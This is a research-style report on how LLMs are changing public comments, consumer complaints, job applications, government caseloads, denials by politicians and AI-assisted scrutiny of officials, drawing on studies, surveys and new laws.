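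Agencies have good reason to care more about what a comment contains than how many people sent it. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law doesn't require agencies to consider volume. Ten thousand copies of "I oppose this rule" give an agency only one argument to answer, while a single letter from an engineer showing that a required valve fails in freezing weather might get the rule rewritten.

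Despite the flood of comments in 2017, the FCC still responded to particular ones and cited some by number. An earlier study by Cassandra Handan-Nader, one of the DOCKET researchers, matched about 1,200 comments to the agency's responses.

Spangher and colleagues count near-identical letters as one comment, which stops a copied letter from dominating their data. This may not work on 10,000 variations of one letter written by an LLM. An agency would have to group those by argument instead.

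The Southern California board is different because its members are local politicians, who were deciding whether cleaner air was worth the cost to households. They had good reason to care how many people objected, which made them easier to mislead with a flood of emails.

### Whose points an LLM makes

If people ask LLMs to write their comments, agencies may receive different arguments from the ones those people would have made themselves. Spangher and colleagues gave five models, the newest of which was GPT-5, the proposals from 558 rulemakings and asked how each rule should change. With plain instructions, between 18% and 30% of the models' claims matched a claim in the human comments on the same proposal. The models were much better at sounding like commenters, as between 65% and 82% of the argument types and stylistic features they used also appeared in the human comments.

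An agency might still find a claim useful if nobody else made it. But the models' claims clearly leaned towards procedure. About 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims were procedural, compared with 16% of people's, and fewer than 1% drew on experience, compared with 6% of people's. Only 5% of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's. Part of that difference probably comes from the question, since asking how a rule should change invites amendments.

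The researchers also looked at cases where a model and a human commenter addressed the same point, and measured how often they took the same side:

| Model | Group it agreed with most | Group it agreed with least |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Government bodies, 68% | Labour unions, 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | Government bodies, 65% | Labour unions, 48% |
| GPT-5 | Industry, 68% | Labour unions, 61% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | Government bodies, 47% | Labour unions, 26% |
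| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Government bodies, 68% | Expert organisations, 40% |

Human commenters took the same side as each other 75% of the time. Unions' positions were relatively unpopular with other human commenters, but the models agreed with unions even less. One reason is that about three-quarters of unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models'.

Telling a model to write as a union member changed its stance, but the model still relied on procedural and economic arguments, and the GPT models' agreement with real unions moved by only a few points. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from comments on other rules worked better, raising the share of its claims that matched human ones from 18% to 25%.

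This suggests LLMs are more useful for expressing what someone knows than for working out what to say. A warehouse worker who describes an accident and asks an LLM to tidy up the account will probably send the agency something it can use. One who only asks for "a comment from a worker" may get a page about compliance deadlines.

At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to analyse comments. If those tools have the same slant, their summaries could leave out the unions' safety concerns even when the unions wrote their own letters. The researchers tested how models write comments, not how they summarise them, so this risk still needs to be checked.

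The differences could also help agencies detect a batch of LLM comments. The models commented on 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, while people collectively addressed 46%. But a campaign could avoid this pattern by telling the model which provisions to attack.

### Checking who is writing

The simplest remedy is to ask people whether they wrote. An agency could email everyone who comments and count only the comments whose senders click a link to confirm. This would have caught letters sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them, if the agency had their real email addresses. It would also exclude honest commenters who miss the email or mistake it for a scam. In Southern California, 167 of the 172 people contacted didn't answer, and some of them may have sent the letters in their names.

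Stronger identity checks place a greater burden on honest commenters. The Southern California agency is considering a secure website for comments, and Planning Magazine describes a proposal to verify who commenters are. But some people have good reasons not to give their names, such as an employee who wants to report that their company is dumping waste. People can comment at local meetings in California under an alias, as the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy points out in *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of a bill on AI and public participation.

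Identity checks also don't stop real people from sending a campaign's words. The analysis describes Objector, a British service that scans planning applications for grounds to object and writes the letters. A couple created it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. Its users are real people who do object to the applications, but planning officers may get far more letters than before.

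### Screening for AI

Some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Kreps and Kriner wrote in 2023 that detection programs could be nearly 90% accurate. Even at that accuracy, agencies could mistakenly screen out comments from honest people.

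Suppose an agency gets 1,000 comments. An LLM wrote 100 of them under false names, 300 came from honest people who used an LLM to help, and 600 came from honest people who wrote without help. A detector that is right 90% of the time about whether an LLM was used flags 90 of the forgeries, 270 of the honest comments written with an LLM's help, and 60 of those written without it. Of the 420 flagged comments, 330 are from honest people.

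People who need help with writing, such as those with disabilities or limited English, would be the most likely to lose their say. A more accurate detector wouldn't solve this, because it would still detect AI use, not forgery.

### Laws against forgery

California passed two laws in 2026 that deal with forged letters. SB 1159, the bill in the committee's analysis, became law on 30 September. Under it, AI systems don't count as people in the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, worried that small local governments might have 48 hours to find a few real people among 30,000 automated comments (KALW, *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions*, 2026).

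If Clevinger is right that CiviClick didn't use AI, the new ban wouldn't have applied to the Southern California emails, even if any carried a forged name. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI companies to provide, but the committee's analysis describes those as tools for images, audio and video, so they would be little help with an email.

The First Amendment Coalition, a press freedom and open government group, opposed the bill because an agency could dismiss an awkward request by declaring that it came from an AI. Legislators responded by protecting people who use AI for their own participation. However, the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), protects them only if their volume of messages is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A reporter who uses AI to send the same records request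 to 400 cities might not qualify.

The other law, AB 1736, covers forgery by any method. Nakano (2026) explains in *Legislative Update* that California already banned lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support or opposition and from writing to officials in someone's name without consent. The new law, signed on 13 July, extends the ban to organisations that employ lobbyists. It places almost no burden on honest commenters, since they have permission to use their own names. But it mainly protects state officials, so it may not cover letters to a regional air board. Enforcing it also requires an investigation, which hasn't happened in Southern California.

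Neither law makes a campaign tell officials who paid for the letters they receive. Ordinary lobbying records can also reveal little. When Chevron's payment was disclosed, for example, the public learned the amount but not what the money bought.

### Reading instead of counting

Agencies could also give less weight to the number of comments, as federal law already allows. A campaign would then gain little by flooding them with LLM-generated comments. Agencies could do this without knowing who wrote each comment, so nobody would have to give up their privacy.

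An agency that looks for new arguments puts people who have an opinion but no technical argument at a disadvantage. In the DOCKET data, 63% of industry comments were mainly about costs and 67% of law firms' comments were mainly about legal issues, which are subjects agencies have to address. Fewer than one in ten comments from individuals were technical. If 5,000 residents say only that they can't afford a new heater, such an agency will treat their comments as one. It could poll people to find out how many share the problem, but a small agency may not be able to afford a poll for every rule.

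The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, asked in October 2026 for views on how agencies should process comments. Large comment counts still attract attention, and until recently people could inflate them without an LLM. In July 2026, Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad showed that anyone could do this on regulations.gov, the website where most federal agencies collect comments. The comment form had a field for the number of people an attached file represented, and the site added that number, up to 999,999, to the public count. Their test on one proposal raised the count from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

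News reports had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules, when the true figure was about 164,000. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that the agency running the website removed a question from the site on 4 September and relabelled the count six days later, but didn't correct the old totals. A maintenance order for one aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and 4 published.

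This fix also slightly disadvantages honest commenters, because a tenants' group that uploads a petition with 5,000 genuine signatures now presumably adds only one to the count.

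## Administrative records: complaints, claims and applications since 2022

People sometimes write to institutions to influence a proposed rule that would affect everyone, but they mostly write about their own case, such as a bank fee they dispute, a benefit they think they are owed or a job they want. Records from before and after ChatGPT's release show some of what changed once LLMs could write these letters.

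Unlike most experiments, these records cover real decisions with money at stake, but nobody assigned people at random to use an LLM.

### Whether complaints written with an LLM win more often

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, collects complaints about banks and other financial companies and publishes how each company responded. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran an AI-detection program on 1,134,512 complaints sent between March 2015 and March 2024. They counted a complaint as LLM-written only if it scored at least 99%. Hardly any complaints met that threshold before ChatGPT came out, but 9.8% did by March 2024.

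After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief, not always money, in 49.3% of the complaints that looked LLM-written and 39.9% of those with an LLM-likelihood score of 5% or less. The 9.4-point gap might exist because LLM users had different problems or stronger cases.

To better isolate the effect of LLM use on relief, Shin and colleagues used two instrumental variables, which affect whether people use an LLM but don't otherwise affect whether they get relief. These were the share of households in each person's zip code with internet access and the share of residents there who speak a language other than English at home. People in areas where either share was higher were more likely to use an LLM. After controlling for the issue, the date, local income and education, and the complaint's content, Shin and colleagues estimated that using an LLM raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage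 points (interval 4.9 to 8.9).

The method fails if companies treat those areas differently for some other reason. Shin and colleagues checked 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found that neither share predicted relief. This is reassuring, but something else could have changed in the same areas when ChatGPT arrived. The two shares also predict LLM use only weakly, so the narrow interval depends heavily on the statistical model being right.

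Experiments with 1,010 people support the result. ChatGPT edited real complaints without changing the facts, and participants played the company's complaint handler, rating from 1 to 7 how likely they were to offer compensation. Edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher than the originals with ordinary participants and 0.32 points higher with people who had worked in finance. In a third experiment, which kept the edited and original complaints about the same length, the gain was only 0.17 points. In a pilot study, complaints that had won money scored 0.53 points higher than complaints that hadn't. The gains from editing were about a third to 60% of that difference, though the participants weren't spending a company's money.

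In the experiments with policy messages, by contrast, LLM text sounded more professional than human text but was no more persuasive. Complaints may be different because many start out hard to follow, and a handler has to work out what happened before deciding anything.

*The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025) examined nearly two million CFPB complaints and found an average payout of $1,470 per successful complaint. If every extra success brought that much, using an LLM would be worth about $100 per complaint. The real figure is probably lower, since the 6.9-point increase includes relief that isn't money.

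*The Hidden Costs* also found that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, claim fraud and attach documents, which made companies more responsive. A chatbot can suggest all three to anyone, but it may also suggest claiming fraud where there was none. Shin and colleagues tried to hold the content of complaints constant, so their estimate may leave out the effect of such suggestions.

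### Who writes with LLMs

Several kinds of organisation took up LLMs about as fast as consumers did. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of the text in large collections an LLM had written or substantially changed:

| Type of text | Estimated LLM share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer finance complaints | 17.7% | August 2024 |
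| Corporate press releases on Newswire | 23.8% | September 2024 |
| Corporate press releases on PRNewswire | about 16% | September 2024 |
| United Nations press releases | 13.7% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| LinkedIn job advertisements, all companies | 3% to 4% | 2023 |

Liang and colleagues' figure for complaints is higher than the 9.8% found by Shin and colleagues, partly because the latter counted only complaints that their detector rated as almost certainly LLM-written. Both methods produce false alarms, but these are small compared with the increase. For example, Liang and colleagues' method put the LLM share of complaints at about 1.5% before ChatGPT existed.

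In most of these collections, the share rose quickly in 2023 and then levelled off. People may have stopped adopting LLMs, or text from newer models may be harder to detect. The figures are also too old to show how much people were using LLMs in late 2026.

New technology usually spreads first among educated people in cities. LLM-assisted complaints were more common in cities, at 18.2% compared with 10.9% elsewhere. But they were also slightly more common in areas with fewer graduates, at 19.9% compared with 17.4%. Shin and colleagues also found that adoption rose first in areas where more people speak another language at home. These figures compare areas, so the LLM-assisted complaints could still have come from the better-educated residents.

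Shin and colleagues call LLMs an "equalizer" because their model suggests that people with a lower chance of relief were more likely to use one. However, the model estimates a single average effect of LLM use, so it doesn't test whether these people gained more from each complaint.

Small and young companies used LLMs more than other companies did. Among small companies advertising jobs on LinkedIn, those founded after 2015 reached an LLM share of 10% to 15% for some kinds of job, while those founded before 1980 mostly stayed below 5%. Large companies already have staff to write their advertisements, so they save less by using LLMs.

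By making writing easier, LLMs may therefore narrow the gap between a start-up and an established company. They do less to narrow the gap between a customer and a bank, because the bank can use an LLM too, for example to write a more convincing refusal. None of these studies measured that.

### When applicants compete

A bank can refund one customer without refusing another. Job applicants compete with each other, so an advantage that everyone has is worth nothing.

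Cui and colleagues studied about five million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work. On 19 April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes a cover letter to fit the employer's job description. Access to the tool increased the tailoring of letters by 0.16 standard deviations. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarizes the study as finding that using AI raised the callback rate by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%. The tool's effects are hard to separate from those of GPT-4, which came out only a month earlier, and Cui and colleagues call their evidence on callbacks suggestive.

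Those figures imply that about 7% of applicants got a callback without AI. With 50 applicants per job, that is 3.5 callbacks. If the employer still calls 3.5 people on average, half the applicants use the tool, and users are one and a half times as likely as non-users to get a callback, then users' chance rises to 8.4% and non-users' falls to 5.6%. If all 50 use the tool, everyone's chance returns to 7%.

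However, the same people may no longer get the callbacks, since tailoring counted for about half as much as before and employers relied more on work history. This is bad for a newcomer who could once have made up for a short record with a careful letter. The economist Judd Kessler, whose argument Narayanan also lists, says that employers now expect a tailored letter from everyone and that it no longer helps an applicant stand out.

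Complaint handlers could learn to ignore polished writing in the same way. Shin and colleagues can't tell whether this has happened, because the public data don't identify the handlers and the study ends in March 2024. If it has, the 6.9-point advantage may already be gone.

### Eighty-four surges

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. They used an LLM with web search to look for examples in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from tax to health, and found 2,288 candidate services.

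A service had to meet three conditions to stay on the list:

- There was a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use.
- Official statements or another good source showed a change in the requests that fitted this explanation.
- The government body or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper, had attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than one in 20 of the services met every condition, which left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. The last condition excluded the most services. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases (69%), and only outsiders blamed it in the other 26.

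The 69% is the share of listed surges that an official blamed on AI, not the share that AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues removed any case in which nobody blamed AI.

Schmitz and colleagues accept that their data can't prove cause, but they argue that so many separate bodies are unlikely to have made the same mistake. This argument isn't very convincing because they searched so widely. If officials or journalists wrongly blamed AI at one in 27 of the services, the search would have found about 84 cases. Officials and journalists also read the same news, and a backlog caused by chatbots is less embarrassing for an agency than one caused by understaffing.

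The numbers are also inconclusive, because only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT came out.

There is better evidence that LLMs changed what people send. In 87% of the cases, the problem came from LLMs producing legally sophisticated text, which officials can see for themselves. Schmitz and colleagues classed 90% of the cases as surges in complexity, 60% as surges in number, and half as both. Someone who would have complained anyway may now send 12 pages instead of one.

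A stronger test would compare services that accept letters of any length with similar services that accept only a short form. If LLM text is causing the surges, requests should have risen more since 2022 at the services that accept letters.

### German courts, US complaints and British MPs

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues cite a German legal news report that cases at some of these courts rose by 55% in 2025, and that the courts largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some letters were over 4,000 pages long. A court that received 1,000 cases in 2024 and could decide 1,000 a year would have ended 2025 with 550 undecided, more than six months' work.

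People seem to be contesting refusals more often when a lot of money is at stake, because doing so is now easy, but there is no evidence that they win more often. If the success rate stayed the same while cases rose by half, more people are getting money they were owed, but more are also losing. The rise came more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so it could reflect better models, wider use or something unrelated to AI.

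In the United States, *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) reports that CFPB complaints had risen fivefold by September 2026, but gives no starting date. It says ordinary people using AI drove the increase. AI can't be the whole explanation unless people now use it far more than they did in 2024. If LLMs still wrote 18% of complaints, the remaining complaints would still be more than four times the original total. Other things can also raise the total, such as the template claims that claims companies have long submitted in bulk for things like flight delays.

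The evidence from British MPs' offices is more anecdotal. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), a senior Labour caseworker told The Guardian in November 2026 that AI emails had grown from a trickle in 2024 to an avalanche, and that half the emails the office received involved AI in some way. A month later, *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) also reported an estimate of half from one staff member, who may well be the same person. The estimate is also a guess, and people in experiments were poor at recognising LLM text.

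Davey, who worked in an MP's office for 18 months, cites a 2026 survey in which staff estimated that email had doubled in a year. In that survey, 64% of staff were struggling to meet the demands of the job, up from less than half the year before. PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs* describes a survey with 627 responses, in which 50.9% of staff reported psychological distress from their work, the highest figure so far.

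The strain is real, but much of it may have little to do with chatbots. The increase Davey describes was in campaign emails, which a constituent can send by clicking a button or pasting in a paragraph, with less effort than asking an LLM to write one. MPs' mail had also been growing for decades. According to PoliticsHome, an MP in the 1950s and 1960s received 12 to 15 letters a week, while most now get well over 200 emails a day.

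Freedom of information requests, which let the public see government records, are a contrast. Drawing on surveys of local council information officers in 2025 and 2026, Worthy reports in *Written Evidence*, to the UK Parliament, that AI use in these requests is still relatively low but adds to the strain on a system already under pressure. Even a few requests can add to that strain if each one is long.

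### A wider voice or stricter gatekeeping

The hopeful reading of these records is that ordinary people are getting a voice that only those with lawyers and lobbyists used to have. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that modern governments ration demand by making their processes difficult, often deliberately. When someone gives up on a valid claim because the form is confusing, they lose money and the government saves it. Some of the increase must be people like this finally applying. Easier access also raised demand before LLMs. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

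The pessimistic reading is that overwhelmed institutions will stop trusting what people write and rely on signals that are harder to fake. They might charge a fee, give more weight to names they recognise, or listen to people they have met. All of these favour people who already have money and connections. Officials could also stop trusting letters simply by reasoning, as in the earlier example, that a flood of them is uninformative once they take no effort to write.

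Both readings have some evidence, from different kinds of decision. Consumer complaints support the hopeful reading, at least up to early 2024. A bank can check a complaint against its own records, so good writing helps it see a valid case. Freelance hiring supports the pessimistic reading, because an employer can't check how good someone will be at a job and had been using the cover letter as a clue.

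Courts and benefit offices fall in between. They can check claims, but checking takes time they don't have. So far the damage seems limited. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects as moderate in most cases, and worse for courts and tax objections. Of the 84 cases, officials responded to the surge in 56% but added obstacles in only 17% (14 cases). Australia's government considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese officials blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain internet addresses. None of these records show MPs or complaint bodies turning to personal contacts, though such a shift would be hard to see in official statistics.

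Schmitz and colleagues still think obstacles could become the usual response, because they are the quickest. An agency that already takes payments can raise a fee during a surge, but it can't rebuild its computer system in time.

### What a fee keeps out

A fee reduces the number of claims, but it can deter a strong claim for a small sum while allowing a weak claim for a large one. Suppose an ombudsman charges £50. Someone with a 90% chance of winning £50 expects to win £45, less than the fee, so they don't apply. Someone with a 10% chance of winning £1,000 expects to win £100, so they do.

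If the fee were refunded to people who win, the first person would lose £50 only one time in ten, an average of £5, and would apply. The second person would still apply. Anyone without £50 to spare couldn't apply, with or without a refund, however good their claim. In many places it is illegal to charge people for applying for welfare benefits, so fees are partly ruled out where they would do most harm.

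Some obstacles to filing are better targeted than others. Dutch homeowners can object to the official property valuations that affect their tax, and companies had been filing objections for them. The government stopped these companies from collecting fees on certain types of request. Residents can still object themselves, though some may have relied on a company to do it.

### Responses that keep access open

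Asking for facts in a fixed format could help more than charging a fee. A bank complaint form could have separate boxes for the date, the amount, what the bank did wrong and what the customer wants, and a place to attach documents. Staff would have a page to read, and polished writing would matter less. The form would also prompt everyone to ask for a refund and send evidence, which richer and better-educated people already do more often without a prompt. The main drawback is that unusual cases don't fit into boxes, so the form would also need a space for explanation, with a length limit.

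Identity checks are easier to justify here than for public comments, because people already have to identify themselves to receive benefit payments. An agency that knows who is applying can limit how many claims each person makes, which stops a single person or company from sending thousands. But that limit doesn't stop someone from sending a 4,000-page letter. People without the right documents will also need another way to apply.

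Governments could also pay some benefits automatically, using information they already have. Nobody would have to write anything to get them, so good writing would give no advantage. But paperwork is only part of the problem. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If everyone who qualified claimed, with or without an LLM, the money would run short, and ministers would have to find more or cut what each person gets.

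Shin and colleagues suggest building LLM help into the complaint website itself, so that people who don't know how to use a chatbot get the same assistance. They also suggest that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike. A regulator could have an LLM rewrite a sample of rejected complaints, then ask handlers who haven't seen the originals to decide the rewritten versions. If many of these succeed, the company has been rejecting complaints because of how they were written.

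Governments have most often responded by using AI themselves, in 21 of the 84 cases (25%), usually for a single step such as sorting public comments. This is quicker than redesigning a service and doesn't turn anyone away. But an LLM that sorts complaints may also favour good writing, and it would do so in every case it handled. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines this problem in LLM decisions on bank complaints. An agency can test for this bias before using such a system by giving the system the same case in plain, polished and broken English.

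Davey thinks AI replies are the best option MPs have for answering mass campaign emails. Staffing budgets have already risen by more than 68% since 2018, and constituents complain when replies are slow or generic. However, almost half of respondents in one poll opposed MPs using AI for anything. An AI reply seems fairly harmless when the constituent only clicked a button, especially if someone in the office still records how many people wrote and why. It would be worse to send one to a person facing eviction, so an MP might do best to let AI answer the campaign emails and spend the time saved on people who need help.

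## Studies of blame and scrutiny: can politicians deny the truth, and can AI help watch them?

Citizens can tell officials what they want by writing to an MP or a regulator, but to reward or punish officials, they also have to find out what those officials did. AI could make this harder, because a politician caught on tape can now claim that the recording is AI-generated. It could also help, because an LLM can read far more public records than any newsroom.

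### Why fakes help people who deny the truth

The liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, is the benefit a politician gains by calling a true but damaging report fake. Realistic fakes can do this harm without fooling anybody, because people who know they exist have a reason to doubt genuine recordings.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works this out with Bayes' rule. A voter sees a damaging recording that has got past a program for detecting fakes:

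probability it is genuine = g(1 − f) / [g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − s)]

Here g is the share of such recordings that are genuine, f is the share of genuine ones the program wrongly flags, and s is the share of fakes it catches. The liar's dividend is one minus the result.

Suppose the program catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 90% of damaging recordings are genuine, a recording it doesn't flag is about 98% likely to be genuine, which leaves little doubt for a politician to exploit with a false denial. If only half are genuine, the likelihood drops to 83%. If fakes then improve until the program catches only 40% of them, it drops to 61%.

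A digital signature that forgers can't copy would remove the dividend for signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones. Suppose half of all damaging recordings are genuine and 80% of the genuine ones are signed. An unsigned recording that passes the better detector is then only 49% likely to be genuine. This could hurt an employee who secretly films a bribe and leaves the signature off, fearing it will identify the phone.

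In practice, g depends on how common voters think fakes are. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. Fact-checkers pick out suspicious material, so the share in an ordinary news feed is probably much lower, but voters may not account for that.

The formula doesn't account for the politician's denial. Innocent politicians nearly always deny an accusation. If guilty ones always did too, voters would learn nothing from a denial. But if only half of the guilty ones deny it, a denial doubles the odds of innocence. In the 83% example, this raises the chance that the recording is fake from 17% to about 30%.

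### What a false denial gains

For *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about one of four real scandals in which a former politician, two of them Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most read about the remark, but in two of the experiments some watched the original clip. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or one that the researchers had written.

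In one false denial, the politician appealed to general doubt, which Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, summarizes as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In the other, the politician blamed opponents who "would say anything to hurt me" and appealed to supporters. The politician called a written story "false and misleading" and a video a deepfake.

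Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The two experiments that used both text and video had these results, in standard deviations of support compared with no response:

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what's true | 0.19 | 0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| My opponents are lying | 0.15 | 0.21 | no clear effect | 0.14 |

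In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal said they wouldn't support the politician if the politician didn't respond, compared with 32% to 34% after a denial. Denials also softened opposition among voters from the other party. Across the text experiments, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among voters in the politician's own party and by 0.17 among those in the opposing party.

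The video results don't rule out a small dividend. About 1,250 people watched a video in 2021, split between three responses, so an effect of 0.1 could easily have gone undetected. The wording also differed. Calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody deliberately faked it, whereas a false story could be a mistake.

The talk of misinformation may not be what helped. In a separate experiment with 2,996 people, the denial that appealed to general doubt beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians could make plain denials long before LLMs existed. Schiff and colleagues point out that these may work better now that people worry about fakes, but their experiments can't test this. The experiments show that lying about a written report helps politicians, but they don't show that AI has made such lies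 more effective.

Voters may also forgive a politician whose denial they don't believe. In the earlier experiments, denials had no clear effect on whether people believed the story. The last experiment asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 36% after either denial.

Fact-checks may eliminate the dividend. In one experiment, adding a statement that rejected the false denial left support about where it would have been if the politician had not responded. However, the denial had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that test, barely distinguishable from zero, so there was little to eliminate. The fact-check also appeared immediately, which rarely happens in practice. AI might shorten the delay. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, describes research suggesting that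 AI could counter election misinformation as fast as false stories spread.

### Whether video is still safe

A newer experiment seems to contradict the reassuring results for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, mostly German students, a real clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then had them read a made-up response in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised.

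On a 1 to 7 scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after falsely calling the video a deepfake, compared with 3.0 each after apologising. The claim also made people more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

But an apology admits to being drunk at work, which would lower most people's opinion of a leader. Everyone in the experiment who saw the clip also saw a response, so the gap could arise because the apology hurt the leader, not because the lie helped. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that suspicion of the video accounted for about a sixth of the gap (0.20 of 1.22 points). Their results are therefore compatible with those of Schiff and colleagues, who compared denials of video only with silence. A politician might gain nothing by calling a video fake, compared with staying silent, and still do better than one who apologizes.

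Two other findings give reason to doubt that video will stay safe from politicians' false claims that it is fake. The share of Schiff and colleagues' participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), people who knew that some clips might be AI-generated correctly identified real ones only 64% of the time. If a third of viewers already suspect that a genuine clip is fake, a politician who says so has fewer people to persuade.

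Fake video can also do more damage than fake text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested invented scandals on 2,085 people and found that fake videos hurt an innocent politician's reputation while text-only fakes did not. Crudely edited videos did as much damage as AI-generated ones. The Source's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments with 5,724 people in 2020, in which deepfakes deceived people no more than other kinds of fake news did. The two studies disagree about whether fake video is more harmful than fake text, but both suggest that fakes can do harm without AI.

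### Real denials

Some politicians made these claims before convincing AI fakes were easy to produce. Schiff and colleagues recount that in 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", though experts confirmed they were genuine.

In a more recent case, in September 2025, President Trump said a video of someone throwing black bags out of a White House window was "probably AI-generated". The White House had already told reporters that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance, according to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal. Smith (2025), writing in Fortune, quotes another remark from the same press conference: "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." The incident was trivial, and the denial failed with reporters because Trump's own staff had already contradicted it, which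 doesn't happen in most scandals.

It can be much harder to establish who wrote old text. CNN reported that Mark Robinson, then North Carolina's lieutenant governor, had left offensive comments on pornography forums in the 2000s. Robinson sued for defamation and later dropped the case, but still denies writing them, Courthouse News reports. He had argued that someone could have faked and backdated the posts. CNN's lawyers called this theory "fanciful" in a filing quoted in Carolina Journal's *Robinson drops defamation lawsuit against CNN, former porn store clerk*. Dropping the lawsuit doesn't prove who wrote the posts, so voters have to judge for themselves.

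None of these cases shows that a denial saved anyone's career. They show only that politicians think it's worth trying.

### Letting an LLM read the records

Much of what officials do is on the public record, but nobody has time to read it all. DOCKET, a system by Spangher and colleagues, shows how an LLM can help. It matches public comments to the wording of US agencies' rules. It has 42.3 million comments, which would take one person about 350 working years to read at one a minute.

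A reporter could run the same search on one rule and ask whether the agency took the rule's wording from a company it regulates. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a real mistake that the company spotted, but the agency would have to give it.

People confirmed only 80% of the matches they checked, so a reporter with 50 matches should expect about 10 to be wrong. The reporter could find the wrong ones in perhaps a day by reading each comment next to the rule. But this wouldn't reveal how many borrowings the system missed, so a search that finds no matches doesn't prove that an agency borrowed nothing.

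False alarms are a bigger problem when misconduct is rare. Suppose a city has signed 10,000 contracts, and in 20 of them an official secretly had a stake in the winning firm. A tool that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 18 real cases and about 200 false ones. A newspaper that printed the whole list would accuse about 11 honest officials for every guilty one.

Mistakes like that would also increase the liar's dividend, because after one newspaper had to apologise for an AI error, any official in a later story could claim that the AI had made things up again. The best protection is to publish the contract itself, so that readers don't have to trust the LLM or the reporter.

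A citizen who asks an ordinary chatbot about an official gets no such protection. Chatbots already make mistakes about voting procedures, which are easier to look up than a politician's record.

Watchdogs also need records to search. LLMs make records easier to request, but AI-written requests add to the strain on the offices that have to answer them.

### Whether people stop believing true reports

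If people trusted all reports less, dishonest officials would benefit without having to deny anything. In an experiment with 897 adults, *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) studied this by teaching Canadians about the deceptive uses of generative AI. It distinguishes between truth discrimination, the ability to tell true from false, and deception bias, a tendency to think everything is false.

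Suppose readers believe 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones. If a lesson about AI changes these figures to 80% and 20%, readers have become better at telling true from false. If it changes them to 60% and 20%, the gap is still 40 points, and readers are just more suspicious. Tulin and colleagues' running title, "Generative AI Decreases Believability", points to a general loss of belief. They also note that some of the most widely used measures against misinformation correct false beliefs but also make people more sceptical.

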